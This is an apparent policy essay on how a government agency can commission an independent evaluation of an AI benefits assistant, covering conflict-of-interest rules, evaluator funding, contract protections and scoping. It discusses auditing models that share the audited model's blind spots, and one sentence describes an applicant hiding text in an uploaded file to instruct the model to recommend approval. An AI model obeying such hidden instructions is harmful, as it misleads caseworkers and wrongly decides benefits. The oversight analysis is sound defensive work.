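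These names come from case law, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, but the rules themselves are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. Under FAR's *Subpart 9.5* (2026), a contractor that helps prepare the work statement for a competitive purchase generally may not supply the system or services being purchased. The exceptions are when the contractor is the only possible source, took part in developing the system, or was one of several contractors that worked on the statement. A contractor may not evaluate its own bids, or a competitor's, without safeguards for objectivity. In one worked example, which resembles the McKinsey case, a contractor that helps a regulator process licence applications may not advise the applicants at the same time or for a reasonable period afterwards.

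The government has been rewriting the whole FAR since 2025, but has barely changed the structure of these rules. Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025), which compares the old and new versions, shows that the interim text keeps the subpart on organisational conflicts and all its section headings. Nearly all federal agencies have adopted the interim texts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The government formally proposed a permanent version of this part in September 2026, but gave no date for a final rule. A separate proposal, published in the Federal Register (2025), would write the three kinds of conflict into the regulation, but the government left it out of the rewrite to deal with later.

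All three kinds can arise in evaluating AI. Unequal access is the one vendors worry about, because an evaluator that sees how the assistant works could use that knowledge to build a competing product. FAR requires advisers to sign agreements with the companies whose secrets they see. The regulation's main weakness is that an agency head, or a senior official with delegated power, can waive any of the general rules by finding that applying it would not be in the government's interest. The waiver request must be in writing and state the extent of the conflict, but it goes into the contract file, where an applicant is unlikely to see it.

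### Europe's notified bodies

The strictest rules on paper are the EU AI Act's rules for notified bodies. A notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither its managers nor its assessors may take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI. They also may not do anything that conflicts with their independent judgement, a rule that applies in particular to consultancy.

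The EU took most of this wording from a general 2008 template for product law. The best-known failure came to light in 2010, when French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality system for years without noticing. The company had deceived its assessors, so a stricter ban on consultancy would probably not have helped. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices tightened the rules for notified bodies and required unannounced inspections.

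These rules already apply to some AI, but to very little of what governments use, and not to the benefits assistant. An agency could still copy the rules into its contract with an evaluator. The agency should probably soften the ban on using high-risk AI, or it will exclude people who know from experience how such systems fail.

### When the evaluator uses the vendor's model

The benefits assistant will make thousands of recommendations in a test, and each must be checked. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so an evaluator may give much of this work to another language model. If that model and the assistant are versions of the same underlying model, the evaluator's model may repeat the assistant's errors. For example, if the assistant mistakes a yearly bonus for monthly pay, the evaluator's model may do the same and mark the recommendation as correct. Using a related model would compromise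 the test even if the evaluator had no money, staff or history in common with the vendor.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a protocol that grades this tie alongside the familiar ones. The protocol scores an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: principal, substrate and evidence. The principal is whoever controls the auditor. The substrate is everything technical that a system depends on, including its model, tools, safety filters and hosting. The evidence scale concerns who could have altered the records without the auditor noticing.

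| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited body pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
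| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI component, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from a protected environment that proves which code ran |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. An audit therefore gets 0 if the auditor uses the same model as the audited system, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. If the vendor won't say which model its product runs on, the substrate score cannot exceed 1.

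The case for grading the substrate rests on some simple arithmetic. Suppose that the vendor's own testing misses 10% of the assistant's faults and that the evaluator, working alone, would also miss 10%. If their misses are unrelated, the share that both miss is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%. If the misses are correlated, the formula gains a second term:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

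Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical, if the miss rates are equal). If both rates are 0.10, the square root is 0.09, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Out of 1,000 faults, both reviewers miss 55, instead of the 10 they would both miss if their misses were unrelated. The evaluator catches only 45 of the 100 faults the vendor missed, instead of 90. An agency that looked only at the evaluator's miss rate would not notice the difference, because that rate is 10% in both cases.

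Hiring more reviewers of the same kind does not solve the problem. By a standard formula from survey statistics, *n* reviewers with correlation ρ are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of reviewers is worth more than two independent ones. Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was worth only about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring generated text, so the correlation in audits could be higher or lower.

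People can share blind spots too. Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that different programmers wrote separately from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, presumably because some inputs are hard for everyone. A human evaluator may misread an ambiguous letter just as the assistant does. For some checks, the evaluator can use a short hand-written program instead of AI, for example to add up the payslips and compare savings with the €16,000 limit. The program will not share a language model's blind spots, though it could repeat a mistake in the agency's own rules.

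The protocol also implies that an external evaluator can do worse than an internal one. Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled how often different kinds of audit would find and report a fault that the audited system had missed. An external firm that uses the system's own model family would do so 8.9% of the time in the worst case, compared with 51.6% for an internal team with different technology and well-protected records. These figures depend on assumed values that nobody has measured in real audits. For the external firm, they assumed that 90% of a same-family reviewer's misses are shared, which leaves it catching 9.9% of the faults, and that it reports nine-tenths of what it catches. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the comparison is a good reason to ask about an evaluator's tools as well as its finances.

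I am less convinced by the rule that the lowest score decides the grade. The internal team gets an overall grade of 1 because it belongs to the audited organisation. An external audit that scores 2 on every scale gets a 2, yet its worst case in the same model is only 45.8%. To their credit, Ghanem and Al-Bander report this themselves and want auditors to publish all three scores. They also wrote the protocol for AI agents that act with little supervision, and consider an ordinary audit enough for a system that only scores applications for a human to decide. The benefits assistant is closer to the second kind, but the arithmetic of shared misses still applies to it, because it depends on how the evaluator checks the answers and not on what the assistant is allowed to do.

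### Three candidates for the benefits agency

Suppose three organisations offer to evaluate the invented assistant. One is a consultancy that helped the agency write the tender, the document that told vendors what to supply. Read literally, the FAR rule on work statements would bar the consultancy from selling the assistant but not from evaluating it. The rule would bar it from the evaluation too if it had helped write the work statement for the evaluation contract, unless another contractor had also worked on that statement.

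The bigger problem is self-review, because the consultancy wrote the requirements. Suppose the tender never mentioned documents in foreign languages, and the assistant cannot read Polish bank statements. To report this fully, the consultancy would have to tell its client that it had forgotten to ask for something important. It could easily decide instead that foreign documents were outside the requirements, which would be true because it had left them out. I would rule the consultancy out as lead evaluator, but it can still explain to the chosen evaluator what each requirement was supposed to mean.

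A university lab that receives research money from the vendor may have a disqualifying conflict, depending on the amount and timing of the funding. The Sarbanes-Oxley list would probably not exclude the lab, because a research grant is not one of the banned services. Under the Yellow Book, the grant is a self-interest threat, and it becomes undue influence if the vendor can delay or veto the lab's publications. A small grant that ended three years ago calls for little more than disclosure. If the vendor pays half of the lab's researchers and will decide on renewal next spring, no safeguard is likely to be enough. In cases between these extremes, the agency could exclude the funded researchers and have another university repeat some of the tests. The agency should also ask about free computing time and free access to the vendor's models, which labs may not think of as funding.

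The last candidate is a testing firm that has no financial or personal connection to the vendor but marks answers with a tool that runs on the vendor's model. It would pass every traditional test in this section except IEEE 1012's rule on shared tools. On the protocol's substrate scale it scores 0 or 1, depending on how much else it shares with the assistant. Its conflict is the easiest to fix. The firm can switch its tool to another company's model, use ordinary programs for the arithmetic, and have people who know the benefit rules mark a random sample of answers without seeing the tool's marks. If the people and the tool often disagree, the agency will know not to trust the tool. The agency should hire this firm if it makes these changes before testing begins.

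### Whether strict rules leave anyone to hire

The practical objection to these disqualifications is that few people can evaluate these systems well, and many of those who can have worked for an AI company, taken its money or built tools on its models. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) described companies' internal evaluations as more mature than independent ones, and the UK government found a shortage of skilled staff in 2025. If the benefits agency excludes everyone with a tie, it may be left with a firm that has no ties because it has never worked on a language model.

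Europe's experience with medical devices shows that a shortage of evaluators is a realistic worry. More than 50 notified bodies had worked under the old rules, but only about 20 had qualified under the 2017 regulation when it took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers queued for certificates, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028 to keep hospitals from running out of devices. The conflict rules caused only part of the shortage, because the new regulation also required more expertise and paperwork.

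The agency could get what it needs from several organisations. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or a consortium when one body lacks the expertise. The benefits agency could put a public audit office in charge, have the testing firm run the model tests and ask welfare lawyers to mark the difficult cases. A specialist with a tie to the vendor could answer technical questions without any say in the conclusions. This costs more to organise, and whoever is in charge must understand enough to notice when the specialist is being evasive.

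Most conflicts attach to a person or a task, so the agency rarely has to exclude a whole firm permanently. FAR restrictions must end on a set date or after a specified event. The Yellow Book lets an audit organisation remove one person and continue the audit. The testing firm needs a different model, which it may be able to arrange in weeks, whereas training a new independent evaluator takes years.

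These replies work less well for small agencies and unusual systems, where there may be only one competent candidate and it has a serious conflict. NTIA points out that people who evaluate their own work may be more forgiving than outsiders. I would therefore still prefer a conflicted outsider to no outsider, but only if the agency publishes the conflict and its reasons for accepting it alongside the evaluation, and somebody without the conflict repeats the most important tests. If the vendor or the evaluator refuses to have the conflict published, the agency should look for somebody else.

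## Appointing, paying and protecting the evaluator

Once the testing firm has replaced its marking tool, it has no ties to the vendor, but it still depends on the benefits agency, which signs the contract, approves the invoices and decides whether to hire the firm again. The agency chose the assistant and an unfavourable report would embarrass it, so it is not a neutral client. Anyone who controls the evaluator's fee, job or right to publish can distort a report without any of the ties that conflict rules forbid.

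### Five kinds of evaluator

The agency could use its own staff, a national audit office, a state testing institute, a private firm or a university. Details vary between countries, but the usual arrangements look like this:

| Evaluator | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who can suppress the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house unit | Agency head | Agency | Agency head | Agency head, unless the law requires publication |
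| National audit office | Parliament has a say in choosing its head, who then chooses what to audit | Parliament | The audit office | Nobody in the agency, though secrecy laws may hold back parts |
| State testing institute | Minister | Ministry | Minister | Minister or the institute's managers |
| Private firm | Whoever signs the contract | The same client, as a rule | Client, on the notice in the contract | Client, if the contract makes the report confidential |
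| University | Agency or research funder | Agency or research funder | Whoever provides the money | Funder, if the contract requires its consent to publish |

Audit offices have the strongest protection. The head of GAO serves a single 15-year term, and Congress can remove them only by impeachment or by a joint resolution for stated causes. The head of Britain's National Audit Office serves ten years and can be removed early only if both Houses of Parliament ask for it. But the benefits agency can't order an audit office to examine its assistant before launch, and audit offices have far fewer auditors than systems to examine. They also depend on politicians for funding each year. In 2025 a US House committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by nearly half, although Congress eventually kept it level.

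State institutes have more technical skill. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR, a leading non-profit evaluator, has between 21 and 50 staff. However, the institute belongs to the ministry that promotes Britain's AI industry, and a minister could shrink it without new legislation. Such institutes also tend to test models in general rather than for a particular use. NIST now runs a voluntary programme that tests any compatible AI model on data its makers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports NIST's warning that early results may not predict how a model performs in real use.

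Evaluators inside the US government have recently become easier to dismiss. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* describes a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter*, that ended Congress's power to shield the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. Congress probably could not give that protection to the director of any new federal institute for evaluating AI. The government has also created a class of career posts whose holders it can dismiss at will, and an in-house reviewer in such a post would risk dismissal by criticising a system that the agency's leaders want. GAO works for Congress, so the ruling does not directly apply to its head.

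Universities and private firms rely mostly on their contracts for protection. A professor with a permanent post won't lose it over one unwelcome report, but the research contract may let the sponsor delay publication for months. A private firm can start sooner and is the easiest to replace.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay evaluators comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, although no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant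 cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two regions that had to have this kind of audit. They picked 233 of the plants at random and changed four things there:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
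- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

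The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported many false readings. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

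At the plants with the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants they had been randomly assigned to than at the plants that had hired them. The new system is therefore unlikely to have worked just by attracting more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary from plant to plant). Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings in the comparison group account for some of the estimated fall, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits rose only from about 57% to 60%, which could be chance. The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern, because plants slightly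 over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

The trial made all the changes together, so it cannot show which of them had the effect. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no plants that year had the other changes without the bonus. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period. They very tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. The regulator acted on the results. It approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that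 funds research on development programmes.

### What carries over to AI

The finding about firms that worked under both systems applies best to AI evaluation. The same people, with the same training and equipment, reported differently depending on whether the audited plant could replace them. An AI evaluator that needs repeat business faces the same temptation to please its client.

Re-checks would work for AI evaluations, but less well than for Gujarat's pollution audits. Suppose the evaluator marks 1,000 of the assistant's recommendations and, to please its client, passes ten that it knows are wrong. If a second team re-marks a random 200, it has about an 89% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, since the chance of missing them all is roughly 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. One bad mark could be an honest mistake, but a firm that expects re-marking has less to gain from inventing results. However,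 re-marking cannot reveal that the evaluator picked the wrong files. If it left out every Polish bank statement, the two teams could agree perfectly and both miss the fault. Gujarat's auditors had much less room to do this because the rules specified which pollutants to measure.

Paying evaluators of AI systems a bonus for accuracy would be risky. In Gujarat, "accurate" meant close to a second reading from the same kind of instrument. An evaluator that finds a new fault in an AI system by an unusual method may well disagree with the second team, and would then lose the bonus despite having done the better job.

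Random assignment requires many qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most capable AI models. An AI evaluator also has to learn how the agency works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years when learning the client's business is expensive.

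The biggest difference from Gujarat is that the benefits agency has conflicting interests in the report. In Gujarat, the plants wanted flattering reports and the regulator wanted accurate ones, so the researchers could take the choice of auditor away from the plants. The benefits agency needs an accurate report on the assistant, but its managers also want to hear that they bought the right product. If the agency chooses and pays the evaluator, it repeats the old Gujarat system, in which the plants chose and paid their own auditors.

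### Ways to pay for AI evaluations

The simplest arrangement is for the agency to pay. This keeps the vendor's money out of the evaluation and lets the agency order the tests it needs. The objection just given applies here, and most strongly when the programme that bought the system pays the fee from its own budget.

The vendor could pay the evaluator directly, as AI companies often do now. Brundage and colleagues fear this could lead to "rubber stamping" of the kind they see in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They also point out that evaluators who need access to a company's next model have a reason to be lenient about the current one. They call for research rather than recommending an alternative, because there is little evidence about which would work.

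Several vendors could instead pay into a shared fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run the fund, with rules on which evaluators qualify and which methods they may use. No vendor would then pay its own evaluator. But if contributions are voluntary and one large vendor supplies half the money, the fund's managers will worry about losing it. A compulsory levy would solve that problem but would require a law. A list of approved methods may also go out of date quickly, although the proposal allows updates.

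A fund still needs a way to match evaluators with systems. Random assignment from an accredited list stops vendors from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but it may send a facial recognition specialist to examine a benefits assistant. The organiser could first select the firms that understand the subject and then draw among them, but if only two qualify, a vendor can build relationships with both.

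Other proposals leave the choice of evaluator to the companies. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours a market in which the government sets safety standards, licensed organisations compete to check AI systems against them, and developers opt in. Competition may lower prices and encourage better methods, but it may equally reward the most lenient checker, as it did in Gujarat, where auditors also needed a licence. Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the conflict-of-interest objection and would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money if they misjudge a system. But insurers only worry about claims they may have to pay. An applicant who wrongly loses three months of benefit may never sue, in which case the insurance would do little to protect her.

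The most complete of these plans, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026), proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee private audit firms, fund their work through fees from AI companies that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which company. This resembles the Gujarat design, except that a neutral official chooses the auditor instead of assigning one at random.

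A company with something to hide can decline to opt in, unless customers or regulators insist. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and the proposal says that recent Supreme Court rulings, including *Slaughter*, are eroding the independence of such bodies. A president who could dismiss its head could influence who audits whom. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns more broadly that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. The clearinghouse is also meant for companies that develop AI models, so Congress would have to widen its role before the benefits agency could use it.

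For the invented agency, the best option available now is to pay the evaluator with public money that someone outside the programme controls. The national audit office, or the finance ministry if the audit office refuses, could hold the fee, draw up a shortlist of competent firms without serious conflicts of interest and pick one by lot.

### An independent office without staff

Public money and a founding statute may not be enough to protect an evaluator. Congress created the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983, after rifles had jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests. The office oversees the armed forces' own tests and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. Its annual report gave it much of its influence. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics,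 Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former Pentagon official William LaPlante says the press and Congress pay attention to the report, and doubts that the Air Force's own testers have the clout to get faults fixed.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. He also eliminated all but one of its senior executive posts and gave it seven days to end its contractor support, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Hegseth wrote in a memo that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* notes that only 106 of the 126 posts had been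 filled, so the actual staff cut was somewhat smaller.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Stopping the support contract also cut off access to test data for about two months, because the contractor ran the database. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff cuts explain only part of this fall, because some programmes had been cancelled or merged. By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 posts, about a third of the original number.

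GAO did not report that the cuts had caused any particular weapon to fail. The department may be right that some of the work duplicated the armed forces' own testing, but it had not shown this publicly. In August 2026, members of Congress complained in a letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) that the department had supplied no analysis to justify the cuts and that the office's annual reports had disappeared from its website. Congress had meanwhile passed a law requiring the department to request enough money for the office to do its job.

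Hegseth weakened the office by cutting its staff, without changing the 1983 law or overruling any test results. The director kept the title, the legal duties and the right to report to Congress, but had far fewer people to produce findings. An agency can weaken an AI evaluator just as quietly by withdrawing the evaluator's specialists or letting its data contract lapse.

### Dismissing the investigators

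A private evaluator is even easier to dismiss, as a British Post Office case involving ordinary accounting software showed. From 1999, the Post Office's Horizon system reported shortfalls at local branches, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran them. In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, it hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to investigate. The MPs and a campaign group for the branch managers accepted the choice, but the Post Office signed the contract and paid the firm.

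Second Sight said in its interim report of July 2013 that it had so far found no system-wide problem, but it described two software defects that had affected 76 branches and criticised how the Post Office investigated shortfalls. The Post Office then set up a mediation scheme and asked Second Sight to examine individual complaints. Minutes that became public in 2024 show that by April 2014 a committee of the Post Office's board was discussing how to end the firm's role.

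In March 2015 the Post Office closed the group overseeing the scheme and gave Second Sight a month's notice, just before its final general report was due. The Post Office said it had completed its own investigations and no longer needed the group. Second Sight finished the report in April. The Post Office treated it as confidential and disputed its findings. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so many times. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024.

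Keeping Second Sight on might have brought the evidence into the open years earlier, but it would not have undone those convictions, most of which came before 2012. The Post Office could stop the work without proving that Second Sight had done anything wrong, because the contract required only notice.

### Contract terms for the benefits agency

The agency should agree on four protections with the testing firm before work starts, while it does not know whether the report will be embarrassing. The figures below are invented.

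**Fixed funding.** The agency transfers the whole fee, say €300,000, to the audit office at the start. The audit office pays the firm 40% when the work begins, 40% when the firm has marked the test files and 20% when it delivers the report, whatever the report concludes. A separate €60,000 pays a second team to re-mark a random fifth of the files. In light of DOT&E's experience, the contract should also fix how long the firm keeps its access to the data and how many specialist days the agency must pay for, so that the agency can't restrict the evaluation by cutting either while leaving the fee unchanged.

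The firm loses the contract for only three causes: leaking applicants' data, hiding a conflict of interest, or still being 30 days late after a written warning. The audit office decides whether one of these has happened. Disagreement with the findings and a change of minister are not grounds for dismissal. The agency can still remove an incompetent evaluator, which matters because guaranteed payment can make a firm lazy.

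A US federal agency could not promise this, because the government normally keeps the right to end a contract for its own convenience, and courts have read that right into contracts that omit it. The agency could still give the decision to end a contract to an official outside the programme and promise to publish the reasons.

The evaluating firm has the right to publish its report. Before it does, the agency and the vendor get 20 working days to point out factual errors and to ask for the removal of personal data or security details. The firm decides whether something is an error, and the audit office rules on removals. The firm then publishes the report with any remaining objections attached. It must keep this right if it is dismissed, so that it can publish whatever it has found by then. The firm also keeps a copy of its working papers and may answer questions from parliament and the courts.

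Vendors will object that an evaluator with a right to publish may reveal trade secrets, and some may refuse to cooperate. The removal procedure addresses most of this concern. If a vendor also wants a veto over the conclusions, the agency should buy from another vendor.

The firm reports outside the programme, sending each draft to the agency's audit committee and the audit office on the same day. The manager who bought the assistant also sees the draft, but cannot ask for a softer version before anyone else has read the original.

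A firm with all four protections may still hold back because it hopes for the agency's next contract. To reduce that temptation, the audit office should choose the next evaluator as well. If the agency breaks the agreement anyway, the firm might win some money in a lawsuit a year or two later, but by then the assistant would have processed at least another 200,000 applications. The audit office's copy therefore protects applicants better than the firm's right to sue.

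## Deciding what the evaluation covers

The testing firm's contract protects it from dismissal but doesn't yet set out what the firm must examine. The benefits assistant has no complete specification, so the agency has to write a scope that defines which system, uses, risks and period the evaluation covers, and what it leaves out. Competent evaluators with different scopes can reach very different verdicts on the same product, as they did with a gunshot detector used by American police.

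### A gunshot detector that was 97% accurate, or 13%

ShotSpotter uses microphones around a neighbourhood to pick up loud bangs. Software locates each bang, then a company employee listens to the recording and decides, ideally within a minute, whether to alert the police. The company, now called SoundThinking, advertised 97% accuracy and paid Edgeworth Analytics, a consultancy, to check the figure. Edgeworth's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) put accuracy at 97.69% for about 672,000 alerts from 2019 to 2021.

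Edgeworth used the company's own data. An alert counted as correct unless a police force reported an error and the company agreed. Because some forces might rarely report errors, Edgeworth removed those that reported least, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But this check cannot reveal errors that no force reports. Officers who find nothing at the scene often can't tell whether somebody fired a gun and left or a car backfired, so they may have no error to report.

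Two city watchdogs evaluated ShotSpotter by what police found when they responded to its alerts. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covered 50,176 alerts over 17 months. Police had recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of those (10.9%). In June 2024, New York's comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, published *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, which found that between 8% and 20% of alerts led to confirmed shootings in the eight months sampled. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 shootings (13%), judged 47 alerts unfounded (5%) and couldn't tell either way for the other 771 (82%).

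SoundThinking objects in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that Chicago audited how the police used the tool, not how well it worked. This is a fair point, because a real shot may leave no evidence. New York's police also said later investigation may confirm more shootings, though they don't track this. On the June 2023 figures, gunfire could have caused anywhere from 13% of alerts, if none of the 771 undecided alerts was a shot, to 95%, if all of them were. Edgeworth's method counts undecided alerts as correct, while the comptroller's leaves them out of the confirmed total.

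Narrowing that range would take a different kind of study, such as one that recorded test shots and fireworks and counted the mistakes. *SoundThinking’s Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that SoundThinking largely skipped validation testing and error-rate analysis.

The New York police contract used another measure, with a target of 90%:

score = alerts / (alerts + shootings not detected + shootings wrongly dismissed)

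In Manhattan in January 2022, the formula gave 102/(102 + 18 + 2), or 84%, which was below the target. But the formula counts every alert as a success, whether or not anybody fired a gun. If ShotSpotter had sent another 100 alerts that month, all triggered by fireworks, its score would have risen to 202/222, or 91%, and it would have met the target.

### Several verdicts on one child-welfare tool

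Since 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide whether to investigate calls about suspected child neglect. The tool uses public records to give each case a score from 1 to 20, which staff can overrule.

The county commissioned two evaluations, and foundations helped to pay for them (Allegheny County, 2018). Hornby Zeller Associates, a consultancy, studied how the county had introduced the tool, while Stanford University measured its effects. Stanford's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 reported afterwards. It counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action, or if somebody reported the child again within two months. Accuracy rose by this measure,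 but the gain partly faded, and faded faster for Black children. Among children the county did not investigate, accuracy may have fallen slightly.

This criterion partly depends on the county's own later decisions. A rise in "accuracy" may mean that investigators agreed with the call screeners more often, which doesn't prove that the children were in danger.

The same researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), later evaluated an updated version of the tool in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, which the county published. They followed children for 180 days. After the county introduced the tool, the share of investigated children whom it removed from their homes fell by 2.7 percentage points. However, the share also fell by 1.5 points in suspected abuse cases, where the tool played no part in the decision. The difference of 1.2 points is only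 a rough guide to the tool's effect, because the county had also changed other policies and COVID-19 had caused disruption.

Researchers also studied whether the tool worsened racial disparities. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), funded by the US National Science Foundation, compared staff's decisions with those the tool would have produced alone. The gap between investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20% with the tool alone, but was 9% in practice. Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of introducing the tool and found that it reduced racial disparities in investigations and home removals. Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, had helped to develop the tool.

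Cheng and colleagues credit the staff with reducing disparities, while Rittenhouse's team credits the tool. Both can be right, because staff who have the tool may treat families more equally than either the tool alone or staff without it. A county that wants to automate the decision needs to compare staff who have the tool with the tool alone, while a county deciding whether to keep the tool needs to compare them with staff who don't have it.

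### The choices in order

To set the scope, the benefits agency first chooses what the firm will test, which could be the language model, the whole system, the caseworkers using it, or the results for the public. Testing the model might mean giving it payslips and checking the figures it extracts. The whole system also includes the scanner, the search through old case notes and the vendor's standing instructions, so it may fail even with a good model, for example if the scanner drops the second page of a letter.

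Caseworkers matter to the evaluation because they make the decision. Suppose the assistant wrongly recommends refusing 500 out of 10,000 eligible applicants, and caseworkers catch 300 of these mistakes. The assistant's error rate is 5%, but the agency wrongly refuses only 2% of eligible applicants. If caseworkers become busier and catch fewer mistakes, the agency will wrongly refuse more people even if the software hasn't changed.

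Results for the public matter most but are the hardest to measure. The Chicago report cites a study of 68 large metropolitan counties which found that ShotSpotter had no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. A detector could pick up every shot and still have no effect on either. The benefits assistant has no such results before launch, so the firm should test the whole system together with the caseworkers who use it, and test the model separately only to find the source of errors.

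The evaluation should also cover how the system will be used, including foreseeable misuses. The Chicago investigators read a sample of 72 police reports of street stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match any alert. Many referred to how often alerts occurred in the area. The city had bought the detector to locate shots, but some officers were using the frequency of past alerts as information about a neighbourhood. The benefits agency should expect similar unplanned uses. Caseworkers may paste the assistant's explanations into refusal letters, and managers may rank caseworkers by how often they disagree with it. An applicant might also hide text in an uploaded document that instructs the model to recommend approval.

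The scope must also list the groups whose results the firm will report separately. The first Stanford evaluation reported results for four age groups, and found that children aged four to six accounted for most of the small fall in accuracy among children the county did not investigate. It compared only Black and white children, who made up over 90% of the cases, so it could not show whether the tool worked worse for children of other races. The benefits agency should include the groups that discrimination law protects, as well as people whose files the software may process incorrectly, such as self-employed applicants with irregular incomes. Each group adds to the number of files the firm must test.

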